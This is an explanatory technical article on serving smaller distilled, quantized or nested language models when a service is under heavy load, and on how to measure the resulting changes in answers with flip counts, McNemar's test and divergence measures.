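# Switching large language models to smaller distilled models under load: methods, changes in behaviour, evaluation and audit

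## What switching to a smaller model under load means

Load-triggered switching is the practice of sending requests to a smaller, cheaper language model while a service is congested. For example, a clerk at an insurer asks an AI assistant to summarise a claim file at six in the morning, and a large language model answers. The clerk submits the same file again at eleven, when requests are arriving faster than the hardware can process them, and a smaller model answers under the same product name. The second summary may be just as good, or it may leave out an exclusion that the first one mentioned. Unless the operator labels its answers, the clerk cannot tell that a different model wrote the second summary.

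The large model answers when capacity is sufficient, and its answers are the standard for comparison. A smaller model is any substitute that needs fewer computing resources. Some substitutes are distilled, meaning developers trained them to imitate the large model. Others are quantized copies, which store the large model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at lower precision. Many are smaller models from the same company, which may not disclose how it made them.

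### How one service answers many people at once

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They process a request in two phases. In prefill, the hardware processes the whole prompt before the first token of the answer can appear. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A long prompt therefore delays the start of an answer, and a long answer keeps the hardware busy for longer.

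During both phases, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far in the key-value (KV) cache. Without it, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation and shares graphics processor (GPU) memory with the model's weights.

A server works on many requests together because reading the weights from memory is slow and, as *PolyServe* (2025) explains, a large batch shares each read among many requests. Memory limits the batch size. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, counts capacity in slots, so *k* servers with *m* slots each can work on *mk* requests at a time, and any further request has to wait.

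In a hypothetical fleet, ten servers with 20 slots each can process 200 requests at once. If each request takes ten seconds, the fleet completes 20 a second. If 22 arrive every second, the queue grows by two a second, and after five minutes 600 requests are waiting. A request that arrives then waits 30 seconds before the hardware starts processing it.

Waits grow long well before demand exceeds capacity, because requests arrive irregularly and take different amounts of time. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals and durations, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average service time, where *u* is the fraction of time the server is busy. The average wait is therefore one service time when the server is busy 50% of the time, nine at 90%, and ninety-nine at 99%. In a fleet that can process many requests at once, waits stay short up to a higher level of use,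 then rise more sharply. Operators want expensive hardware to be busy, so they tend to run close to the level where a small rise in demand makes waits much longer.

Operators set latency targets, also called service-level objectives, for the delays they consider tolerable. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) lists the common measures, including the time to first token and the time per output token. A target usually applies to a high percentile, so that, for example, 95% of requests must receive their first token within a set time. Chat needs a quick first token, whereas a programmer waiting for a block of code may care more about how quickly the rest arrives.

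*BrownoutServe* (2025) tested vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, under a load that doubled after 75 seconds. vLLM met its latency targets before the surge, but afterwards its prefill time peaked 24% above target and its decoding time 60% above. Under bursty traffic with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, about 74% of prefill measurements and 99% of decoding measurements missed the target. The exact figures deserve some caution because vLLM was the baseline against which the researchers promoted their own system, but queueing theory also predicts longer delays under such surges.

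### What the smaller model changes

To make a distilled model, developers run the large model, called the teacher, on many prompts and record its answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Then they adjust the weights of a smaller model, the student, until its outputs come close to the teacher's. Because the student has fewer weights, it needs less computation and memory per token. It resembles the teacher most closely on the kinds of prompt that the training covered. On other kinds it can differ more, by an amount that depends partly on which differences the training method penalised.

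Suppose the smaller model in the invented fleet completes a request in six seconds instead of ten. The same 200 slots now complete about 33 requests a second, and the queue of 600 clears in under a minute. It clears this quickly only if the operator already keeps the smaller model in memory, which takes up space the large model could have used.

Users who ask again can cancel the gain. Sanabria works through an example, again with made-up figures, that compares a strong model with its distilled sibling. The sibling takes 60% as long as the strong model per answer, but 60% of its answers fail the user, and 80% of those users ask again. Each task then takes 1.92 attempts on average, so the distilled model uses 42% less energy per task than the strong one but 15% more slot time. At those rates, the fleet above would clear about 17 tasks a second, down from 20 with the large model, and the queue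 would grow faster after the switch.

That example assumes that the strong model never fails and that its substitute fails 60% of users, which is a very high rate. With the same speeds and the same tendency to ask again, the break-even point is a 50% failure rate. A decent smaller model should fail far less often than that on ordinary requests. The danger is greater in a service that gets mostly hard requests.

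### Four reasons for a switch

Congestion is only one reason a service might replace one model with another. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models, has switched models for three different reasons.

The first reason for switching is load. In the discussion thread *So, how exactly does Gemini CLI decide between Pro and Flash?*, Gemini CLI's developers wrote that the tool moved from the larger Pro model to the smaller Flash after two or more slow responses and stayed with Flash for the rest of the session. They attributed the slow responses to overwhelming demand in the week after release. Google's later documentation, *Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini CLI*, states that when Gemini 3 Pro is overloaded, the tool asks the user whether to keep trying or fall back to Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. According to Google's *Model routing*, asking is the default, but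 a few internal calls, such as those that complete a half-typed prompt, switch silently.

Some systems also switch to a smaller model when a request seems easy. Gemini CLI's automatic setting classifies each prompt as simple or complex and sends the simple ones to Flash, regardless of the load on the large model. A component that chooses the model before any answer is generated is called a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that considers the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and any preference the user states. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite policy at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which uses the expensive model for everyone until it is overloaded and then degrades service uniformly.

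A service can also switch models when a user exhausts a quota. Gemini CLI offers a less capable model once someone reaches the daily limit for the better one, and at the launch of GPT-5, ChatGPT sent requests beyond the limit to "mini" versions. These switches depend on the user's own consumption, so they can happen even when the service has spare capacity.

Finally, a safety check can trigger the switch. Several of Anthropic's Claude models run classifiers, automated checks that screen requests for help with cyberattacks, among other things. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can have another Claude model answer requests that the classifier declines. Overload never triggers this switch, and the customer receives the overload error instead. But if the fallback model is overloaded, the customer receives the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models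 in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's own applications notify the user of the switch, label which model answered, and keep the conversation on the less capable model until the user changes it back.

Switches triggered by load, quotas, safety checks or routing all work in much the same way. The system has to choose a substitute model, pass it the conversation, decide how long to keep using it and record what happened. Evidence about quotas or safety checks is therefore useful for those steps. It is weaker on quality, because the reason for a switch determines which requests the smaller model receives. A router that works well sends it the easy requests, whereas a uniform switch under load sends it hard and easy ones alike, because congestion depends on what other users are doing at that moment. A finding that users lose little when a router picks the smaller model therefore does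 not carry over to switching under load.

### The alternatives and what they cost

If an operator bought enough hardware for the busiest hour, most of it would stand idle for most of the day. Sometimes the hardware is also unavailable. Risvik and colleagues describe GPU shortages as persistent and adding more headroom for Bing as infeasible.

Machines added only when demand rises tend to be ready too late, although adding them this way sounds cheaper. A new copy of a model has to start its software, load its weights and prepare its memory before it can answer anything. In the experiments in *OServe* (2026), reloading a large model from scratch took minutes. In *Vortex* (2025), which concerns machine-learning services more generally, the scheduler went from four servers to seven when demand rose from 70 to 130 queries a second. The new servers stalled while they loaded their models, and delays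 stayed high for about 2,000 further queries. *CoCoScale* (2026) tested a scheme from Alibaba that adds capacity when utilisation crosses a threshold. The scheme met the latency target for 41% to 91% of requests on a moderate trace of demand, and for at most 2.4% on a trace that was 4.4 times heavier.

Several methods shorten the delay. In the Vortex experiment, loading the models at the first sign of the surge avoided the stall. *OServe* copies weights between GPUs over fast links, and *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* describes "hot switching", which skips the cold start and changes a model's serving capacity within seconds. *FLYING SERVING* (2026) regroups GPUs during bursts, so that those that work together on single requests in quiet periods run separate copies of the model and answer more requests at once. These methods use existing hardware better and may postpone the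 need for a smaller model, but rearranging GPUs no longer helps once all of them are busy with the right work.

Queueing preserves the quality of the answer but makes the user wait. In March 2026, customers in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Pro does not responds or responds very slow* complained that each prompt took 10 to 15 minutes. These complaints are unverified, but for someone in the middle of a task, a wait that long is hard to distinguish from an outage.

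Refusing new requests protects those already being served. In *I'm paid, but 503 Error*, a post on Google's developer forum, PangMoo, a paying developer within the contract's limits, describes receiving "The model is overloaded" more than ten times in a week, shortly before a planned launch. The advice in reply was to retry automatically with growing pauses, which leaves the customer to manage the wait. A provider can also ration use. In March 2026, Anthropic made users' five-hour allowances run out faster at peak hours, days after temporarily doubling the allowance for off-peak use, according to The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026).

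It is unclear how often providers switch to a smaller model instead of turning customers away. Sanabria writes that congested providers degrade their service rather than refuse customers, by using smaller or quantized models, cutting the computation spent on reasoning or limiting how much text the model may read. He offers this as the premise of a mathematical model, without measurements, and the overload errors at Google and Anthropic show that it is not always true. Anthropic denied the practice in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025): "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Gemini CLI remains a clearly documented case, though it involves sibling models rather than a student that Google distilled for the purpose.

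### The system that was tested and the system that answers

The central problem for anyone judging whether a service is fit for serious decisions is that the system evaluated beforehand may not be the one that answers at peak demand. Evaluators normally test a named model on hardware with spare capacity. Suppose they find that the large model is right 95% of the time, and the smaller model, which they didn't test, would have been right 85% of the time. If the smaller model handles 5% of the year's requests, average accuracy is 94.5%, a drop hardly anyone would notice. But during the busy hours, when the smaller model answers, the error rate triples from 5% to 15%. Those hours may matter most when demand surges because something has gone wrong, as it does for an insurer after a storm.

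Switching to a smaller model can change the pattern of errors as well as reduce the number of correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card compares models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, which they attempted without web access. The larger reasoning model answered 55% correctly and its mini version 22%. But the mini version also gave fewer wrong answers (26% against 40%), because it declined to answer far more often.

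Tests on part of the traffic can miss problems that appear only at full load, even when nobody has planned a switch. Risvik and colleagues describe a new Bing feature that increased the number of calls to a shared model service. The feature passed its tests on a fraction of the traffic, where capacity was sufficient. After full release, a spike of less than ten minutes pushed one datacentre past its limit. The shared service cut back its work and stayed available, but the programs that depended on it kept calling. The share of repeated queries that returned identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

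The incident behind Anthropic's denial began in August 2025, when a fault sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It too involved no smaller model. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests had gone to the wrong servers were likely to be sent there again. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

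## Ways to provide a smaller model

A service can switch under load only if the substitute is ready beforehand. The operator can prepare a separate model, train the large model to contain smaller versions of itself, or keep the same model and use less computation per answer. These options vary in memory use, switching speed, and how much their answers are likely to differ from the large model's.

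### A separately distilled model

A separate model takes the most memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model fills 24 GB, and a 9-billion-parameter substitute beside it adds 18 GB, which the server could otherwise use as cache for more requests. A copy of the large model quantized to 4 bits would need only about 6 GB. If the operator keeps the substitute on disk instead, it has to load before the switch can happen. *BrownoutServe* gives a loading time of 30 to 90 seconds for the kind of model it studies. The substitute also can't use the large model's key-value cache, so it has to process an ongoing conversation again from the start.

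How closely a distilled model follows the large one depends on the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Token-level distillation compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's on the same text, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*T* ‖ *S*) = Σ *T*(*a*) ln [*T*(*a*) / *S*(*a*)]

Here *T*(*a*) and *S*(*a*) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *a*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose the text so far is "The policy does not cover damage from". The teacher gives "flooding" 60%, "storms" 30% and "mould" 10%, and the student gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0, or about 0.16. Moving some of the student's probability from "flooding" to "storms" would reduce it.

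Training on the teacher's written answers is simpler than matching its probabilities, and works even when the teacher's owner doesn't release them. If the teacher wrote "flooding", the loss is −ln *S*("flooding"), which keeps falling until the student gives "flooding" a probability of 100%. The student learns nothing about "storms" unless the teacher writes it in another answer. With a very large number of sampled answers, both methods would push the student towards the same probabilities, but developers often have only one answer per prompt.

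*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared training on written answers with training on the forward divergence above and on the reverse divergence, *D*(*S* ‖ *T*), computed on text the student generated. The forward divergence penalises the student for giving low probability to any output the teacher considers plausible, which can make a small model spread its probability over too many options. The reverse divergence penalises the student for producing outputs the teacher considers implausible, so the student concentrates on the teacher's main options.

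Neither loss guaranteed an improvement. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 53% of a set of maths problems before it was distilled from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which solved 62.5%. Afterwards it solved 46% when trained on written answers, 46.5% with the forward divergence and 50% with the reverse. All three distilled versions improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, from 30% to about 45%. A distilled model from Google's Gemma family improved on both tests. An operator therefore can't infer from a good average score that a distilled model kept its earlier skills.

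Part of the problem is that a strong teacher can rate a weak student's work inaccurately. When Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts by the Qwen student at the same maths problem, the loss favoured the wrong attempt on 35% to 39% of problems, and larger teachers barely helped. Results improved when they first retrained the teacher to write more like a small model. The Qwen student then solved 61.5% of the maths problems.

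A student trained by imitation also may not learn the limits of its own knowledge. Suppose the teacher answers questions about an insurer's policy forms accurately and without hedging. The student learns to answer without hedging too, even about forms whose details it couldn't retain. The teacher's "I don't know" answers mark gaps in the teacher's knowledge, but the student has more gaps, and different ones. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its words doesn't remove the problem, because neither loss compares the student's confidence with how often the student is right.

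Zhan and colleagues suspect that teachers rewarded for guessing during reinforcement learning pass on overconfidence in this way. Their evidence comes from students of teachers that had been deliberately altered to be bad to learn from, so this remains a hypothesis about ordinary distillation. Some of those students reached a correct intermediate answer, then changed it to a wrong one while "checking" it. When the teachers continued from the same text, they kept the correct answer 89% to 95% of the time.

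### Smaller models inside the large one

A nested model contains smaller versions of itself, all sharing one set of weights. *MatFormer* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three American universities, does this by slicing the feed-forward layers.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. Each has an attention part, which draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's vector *x* by a matrix *W*₁ to get values for a long row of hidden neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *W*₂ to return to the original size. Each neuron has its own row in both matrices, so a smaller version can stop after the first *m* neurons:

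FFN*ₘ*(*x*) = σ(*x* · *W*₁[first *m* rows]ᵀ) · *W*₂[first *m* rows]

*MatFormer* uses four widths: an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the neurons. Each training step picks one width at random, trains it to predict the next tokens of ordinary text without a teacher model, and updates only the weights used. The first eighth of the neurons takes part in every step, so it learns to work alone, while later neurons learn to add to it. After training, the operator can also mix widths, for example by using a quarter of the neurons in the early layers and half in the later ones. This gives hundreds of intermediate sizes that were not explicitly trained.

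The largest language model in these experiments had 850 million parameters and contained smaller versions with 696, 620 and 582 million. The reduction is modest because attention and the vocabulary table stay whole. On unseen text, the smallest version had a loss of 2.970, against 3.017 for a model of the same size that the researchers trained separately (lower is better). The full-size model did slightly worse than its separately trained counterpart, at 2.846 against 2.840. When the researchers trained the full-size model more often, its loss fell to 2.829, but the smallest version's rose to 3.010. A service that uses the large model for most of the year would probably prefer the second training method.

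Training the nested versions took as much compute as training all four models separately, so the savings are in memory after training. The nested versions also chose the same next token as the full model up to 11.5% more often than separately trained models did. For load-triggered switching, that agreement may matter more than the gain in accuracy, because a user who repeats a request is less likely to get a different answer.

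Cai, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXTRON*, start from an existing model, so nesting takes much less compute. They run 512 samples through it, score each neuron and attention head by how strongly it responds, and reorder the weights so that the most active come first. When they halved the feed-forward layers of one model, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 9 to 194 even with sorting, and to 1,902 without it. They therefore train randomly chosen slices together with the full model. They then train small selector networks to choose each layer's widths based on a latency target and, in one version, the current token.

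For Meta's Llama 2 7B, this took under 5% of the tokens used in the original training. Cutting latency by about half lowered the average score on six tests from 69.4% to 61.8%. Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, a separately compressed model with fewer parameters, averaged 62.1% but did far worse on the exam questions in MMLU (26% against 37%). The latency figures come from a GPU serving one request at a time, so they don't show what a busy server would gain. Cai and colleagues also found, on a smaller model, that shrinking hurt predictions of German and Korean text more than predictions of code, so a test in the wrong language or domain could make a slice look safer than it is.

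In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extended nesting to a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They nested 9- and 6-billion-parameter versions inside NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano V2, which combines attention with Mamba layers. Mamba layers keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache. The researchers used a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher and the forward divergence as the loss.

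Training had two stages. The first used 65 billion tokens in sequences of about 8,000, and each model size received a third of the samples. The second used 45 billion tokens in sequences of about 49,000, because reasoning models write at length. This second stage raised the 6-billion-parameter version's score from 57% to 68% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam. Equal shares in this stage made the full-size model worse, so it received 50% of the samples, the 9-billion version 30% and the 6-billion version 20%.

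| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MMLU-Pro | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested 6B | 68.1% | 53.8% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Nested 9B | 75.4% | 62.5% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Nested 12B | 75.8% | 63.3% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Separately compressed 9B | 71.4% | 63.0% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| Original 12B | 72.5% | 65.3% | 78.5% | 77.4% |

The nested 9-billion-parameter model matches the separately compressed one on average, but there is no separately compressed 6-billion model to compare with the nested one. The full-size model kept its average only because gains in maths offset losses of about two points on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The size of the drop also depends heavily on how hard the test is. On MATH-500, an easier maths test, the nested 6-billion model scores 96.5% against 97.7% for the nested 12-billion model, but on GPQA it falls more than nine points behind.

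The whole run used 110 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 750 billion for compressing the two smaller models separately. All three sizes together take up 24 GB, while separate 9- and 12-billion-parameter models take up 42 GB. To get that memory saving during a surge, the serving software must run different slices of the same weights on demand. Taghibakhshi and colleagues tested the sizes one by one and left run-time selection to future work, so their results cover the quality of the smaller models but not switching between sizes.

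### Fewer layers and less reasoning

An operator can also make a model shallower by skipping layers. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a service can skip a layer by passing the vector on unchanged. Taghibakhshi and colleagues remove each layer in turn, measure how much the model's outputs change, and keep the layers whose removal changes them most. They also train the model to work without the missing layers. Dropping layers without such training is riskier, because later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Risvik and colleagues describe layer reduction at Bing.

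Lowering the reasoning effort leaves the model's weights unchanged and reduces how much it writes before it answers. If a typical reply contains 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 of answer, cutting the reasoning to 1,000 removes two thirds of the decoding work and keeps the cache smaller. The change needs no extra memory and can apply from the next request. Anthropic has changed this setting in Claude Code, its programming tool. Prompts take as long to process as before, so the method helps little when long documents cause the congestion. The weights still hold the same facts, but the model has fewer tokens in which to work through a hard problem or correct its mistakes.

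Nesting also allows finer control over compute, because the model size can change within a response. *Star Elastic* (2026), a successor to the Nemotron work, puts 23- and 12-billion-parameter versions inside a 30-billion reasoning model and can use one size for the reasoning and another for the answer. The paper reports up to 16% higher accuracy and 1.9 times lower latency from choosing the size for each phase. Its quantized versions are also nested, so an operator can combine a smaller size with lower numerical precision.

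### Merging experts during a burst

*BrownoutServe* changes part of the model while it runs. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many small networks called experts and send each token to a few of them. This saves computation for a single request. In a large batch, though, the tokens are sent to almost every expert, so the GPU has to read the weights of many experts that each process only a token or two.

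The remedy is to distil groups of two, four or eight experts into one merged expert, which is trained to reproduce the group's outputs. In the researchers' example, a batch of 20 tokens would normally use eight experts. With the threshold at 0.6, the busiest experts must keep at least 60% of the tokens, so the three busiest keep 12. Two merged experts process the other eight tokens in place of the remaining five experts, so the GPU reads five experts instead of eight.

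A controller measures the latency that 90% of recent tokens stay under. If this latency exceeds the target, the controller multiplies the threshold by 0.8, which sends more tokens to merged experts. If the latency falls below 80% of the target, the controller raises the threshold by 0.1. Changing the threshold takes almost no time, so it can happen between tokens. Changing the group size takes longer because the server has to load different merged experts.

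The researchers compared this method with vLLM in the surge test described earlier, using a Qwen model with 14.3 billion parameters and 60 experts per layer. These are the shares of measurements that missed the latency target:

| Prompts | Phase | vLLM | With merged experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Prefill | 73.7% | 7.1% |
| ShareGPT | Decoding | 98.9% | 8.6% |
| Alpaca (short instructions) | Prefill | 94.3% | 4.6% |
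| Alpaca (short instructions) | Decoding | 98.9% | 9.1% |

The headline 90.28% reduction is a difference in percentage points, from 98.85% to 8.57%. The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit, because in the latency trace of this test the researchers ran vLLM without its optimised code for mixture-of-experts models. In a separate test against standard vLLM, merging experts raised throughput by 7% to 32%, compared with up to 107% against the slower version.

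During the ShareGPT burst, the threshold averaged 0.64 in prefill and 0.52 in decoding. At similar fixed thresholds, accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions fell by about 3% to 4%, with larger losses on the two harder sets. Nobody measured the quality of the answers written during the burst. The extra memory depends on how many experts are merged together. Merging eight at a time adds eight experts to every 60, or about 13%, and merging in pairs adds 50%. Since the threshold can change during an answer, a record that names only the model would not show how much of the answer came from merged experts.

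### Speculative decoding, which leaves the answer unchanged

Speculative decoding uses a small model to speed up the large one without replacing it. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The small model then drafts the next few tokens from there.

With the right acceptance rule, the output has exactly the large model's probabilities. If the small model proposes token *a* with probability *q*(*a*) and the large model would give it *p*(*a*), the system accepts it with probability min(1, *p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)). After a rejection, it draws a new token with probability proportional to max(0, *p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)). Suppose the large model would write "covered" 70% of the time and "excluded" 30%, and the small model drafts them 90% and 10% of the time. The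 system accepts "covered" in 7 of every 9 cases, which gives 70% overall, and always accepts "excluded", which gives 10%. The remaining 20% are rejections, which all become "excluded", so the final split is 70 to 30, the same as the large model's.

The speed-up depends on how often the models agree. In *MatFormer*, using the smallest version to draft tokens for the 850-million-parameter model made decoding 11% to 14% faster, or 14% to 16% faster when the two shared an attention cache. A separately trained draft model made decoding 8% to 10% faster.

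Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them, gives less of a speedup as load rises. When a server has few requests, its GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so checking five tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. In a large batch, the GPU's arithmetic units are already busy, and every rejected token leaves less computation for other users' requests. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, each pass produces 3.4 tokens on average but requires the large model to process five positions. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, the large model therefore does nearly 50% more work per token, before counting the drafting. The load at which speculative decoding stops helping depends on the hardware and on the length of the conversations, since reading a long cache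 can keep memory the bottleneck at higher loads.

An operator can use speculative decoding in quiet periods and turn it off as the batch fills, with no effect on quality. The draft model is already in memory and could substitute for the large model, although a model good enough to draft a few tokens may be too weak to write whole answers.

### Comparison of the options

| Option | Extra memory | Speed of switching | Likely change in behaviour |
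|---|---|---|---|
| Separate distilled model | All of its weights | Immediate if already loaded; otherwise tens of seconds or more | Potentially large, and uneven across tasks; confidence may not match knowledge |
| Quantized copy | About half of the large model's memory at 8 bits, a quarter at 4 bits | As for a separate model | Usually smaller than with a separate model, but individual answers can change |
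| Nested model | Almost none | Potentially immediate, with software that can run slices | Closer to the large model than a separately trained one in *MatFormer*; larger losses on hard questions |
| Fewer layers | None | Potentially immediate | Depends on whether training prepared the model for it |
| Lower reasoning effort | None | From the next request | Same knowledge, with more risk on problems that need many steps |
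| Merged experts | About 13% to 50% more expert weights in the model tested | Between tokens | About 3% to 4% lower accuracy at the thresholds used in the burst; more if the threshold falls further |
| Speculative decoding | The draft model, or almost none if nested | Between tokens | None with exact acceptance, but little or no relief at high load |

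## Measuring how the answers change

Operators often judge a smaller model by comparing its average score on a test with the large model's. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions about insurance claims. The large model gets 900 right and the smaller one 880, so the score falls by two points. Item by item, the results could look like this:

| | Smaller model right | Smaller model wrong |
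|---|---|---|
| **Large model right** | 840 | 60 |
| **Large model wrong** | 40 | 60 |

A flip is an item on which one model is right and the other is wrong. The table contains 100 flips (10% of the items), 60 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The two scores alone are compatible with anything from 20 to 220 flips. With 50 flips in each direction, the scores would have been identical. The 40 gains also don't help the 60 customers who would have had a correct answer from the large model.

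### Testing whether the loss is due to chance

McNemar's test looks only at the flips. If *b* is the number of losses and *c* the number of gains, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 20² / 100 = 4

If the models were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a statistic of 4 or more would occur about 4.6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.046). This calculation omits the continuity correction, a small adjustment for flips being whole numbers. With the correction, *p* is about 0.057. The result is therefore borderline at the usual 5% threshold, and conclusions should depend little on which side it falls.

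An evaluator who compared only the two totals, as if the models had answered different questions, would get a *p* of about 0.15 and might dismiss the loss. If the same two-point drop consisted of 20 losses and no gains, the statistic would be 20, which is very strong evidence of a real decline.

A test with too few questions can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that the models are equivalent. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 309 published comparisons between quantized Llama 3.1 models and their originals. About 6% showed a detectable difference and 17% showed equivalence to within two points, but 78% had too little data to establish either. To show that a loss is tolerable, an evaluator has to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand and test whether the actual loss is smaller, as in a non-inferiority test.

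### Flips in quantized models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One 8-bit scheme caused almost no flips. Larger models had fewer flips, though 3% to 8% of Llama 2 70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits.

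Quantizing a model can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance mostly changes answers with small margins, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5% of this model's correct answers and 13% of its wrong ones. Many of the gains are therefore probably one uncertain guess replacing another, and they don't suggest that the quantized model has learned anything.

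Flips can matter even when the score stays the same. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely matches the test. But on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded, the models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers. With load-triggered switching, two customers with identical claims can also get different decisions because one of them applied at a busy time, even if the average decision is equally good at all hours.

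The pattern is common in published results. Across Singh's full collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median share of items that flipped was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but 128 of those contained flips. Recent quantized models flipped on about 5% of items, against 14% for older ones, but in both groups the share of items that flipped was about five times the change in score. These results aren't a random sample, because volunteers chose which of the older models to submit and a vendor evaluated its own recent ones.

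Flips also leave out cases where the two models give different wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues found that counting these raised the total by another 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests. For an insurer, wrongly rejecting a claim and paying slightly too much are both errors, but with very different consequences.

### Flips that would happen without a switch

Language models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so the large model can give different answers to the same question. An evaluator can separate this noise from the effect of the switch by running each model at least twice on every item.

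Suppose the large model has probability *a* of getting a particular item right, and the smaller model has probability *b*. For independent runs, the chances of a flip are:

- large model against itself: 2*a*(1 − *a*)
- smaller model against itself: 2*b*(1 − *b*)
- large model against smaller model: *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*a* − *b*)². Averaged over all items, this excess is zero only if the two models have the same chance of success on every item.

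In the insurance example, suppose that when each model is run twice on the same items, the large model changes its answer on 6% of them and the smaller model on 8%. The average is 7%, so only three points of the 10% reflect a real difference between the models. That is still a large difference, because it corresponds to a typical gap of 17 percentage points in the chance of getting an item right (the square root of 0.03). A clerk who submits a file twice would see the answer change 10% of the time if the system switched models in between, and 6% of the time if the large model answered both times.

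McNemar's test already allows for this randomness when it compares one run of each model. Repeated runs help to interpret the number of flips and make small losses easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it.

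On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points between typical models. Pairing the models' results on each question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The evaluator should average each model's answers to a question before comparing the models on that question. Five answers to each of 1,000 questions should not be counted as answers to 5,000 questions, because the repeated answers don't measure how the models would do on other questions.

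Harmless changes in wording can also cause flips. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models judge Korean customer-support dialogues by written rules. In one part of the study, rewording a rule as a negative changed from 3.8% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. These models come from different companies, so the gap doesn't measure what happens when one service switches to a smaller model. But it is a reason to include several wordings of each question in a test, because a smaller model may match the large one on the wording the evaluator picked and differ on the ones customers use.

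### How far the probabilities move

Counting flips requires questions with known answers. An operator who can read both models' token probabilities can instead measure how much those probabilities differ on any text. The large model writes an answer, and both models then compute probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Averaging the KL divergence, the training loss described earlier, over all the tokens gives a measure of the difference.

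KL divergence can rise without any visible change in the answer. In the earlier example of a policy that does not cover flooding, the divergence between teacher and student was 0.16, but both models would pick "flooding" as the most likely word.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied how often such differences change the most likely token in 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. A simpler measure, total variation, predicted the changes best. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the flooding example, the student gives "flooding" 20 points more than the teacher and "storms" 20 points less, so the total variation is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. When total variation averaged 0.03 over many tokens, the most likely token changed roughly 3% of the time.

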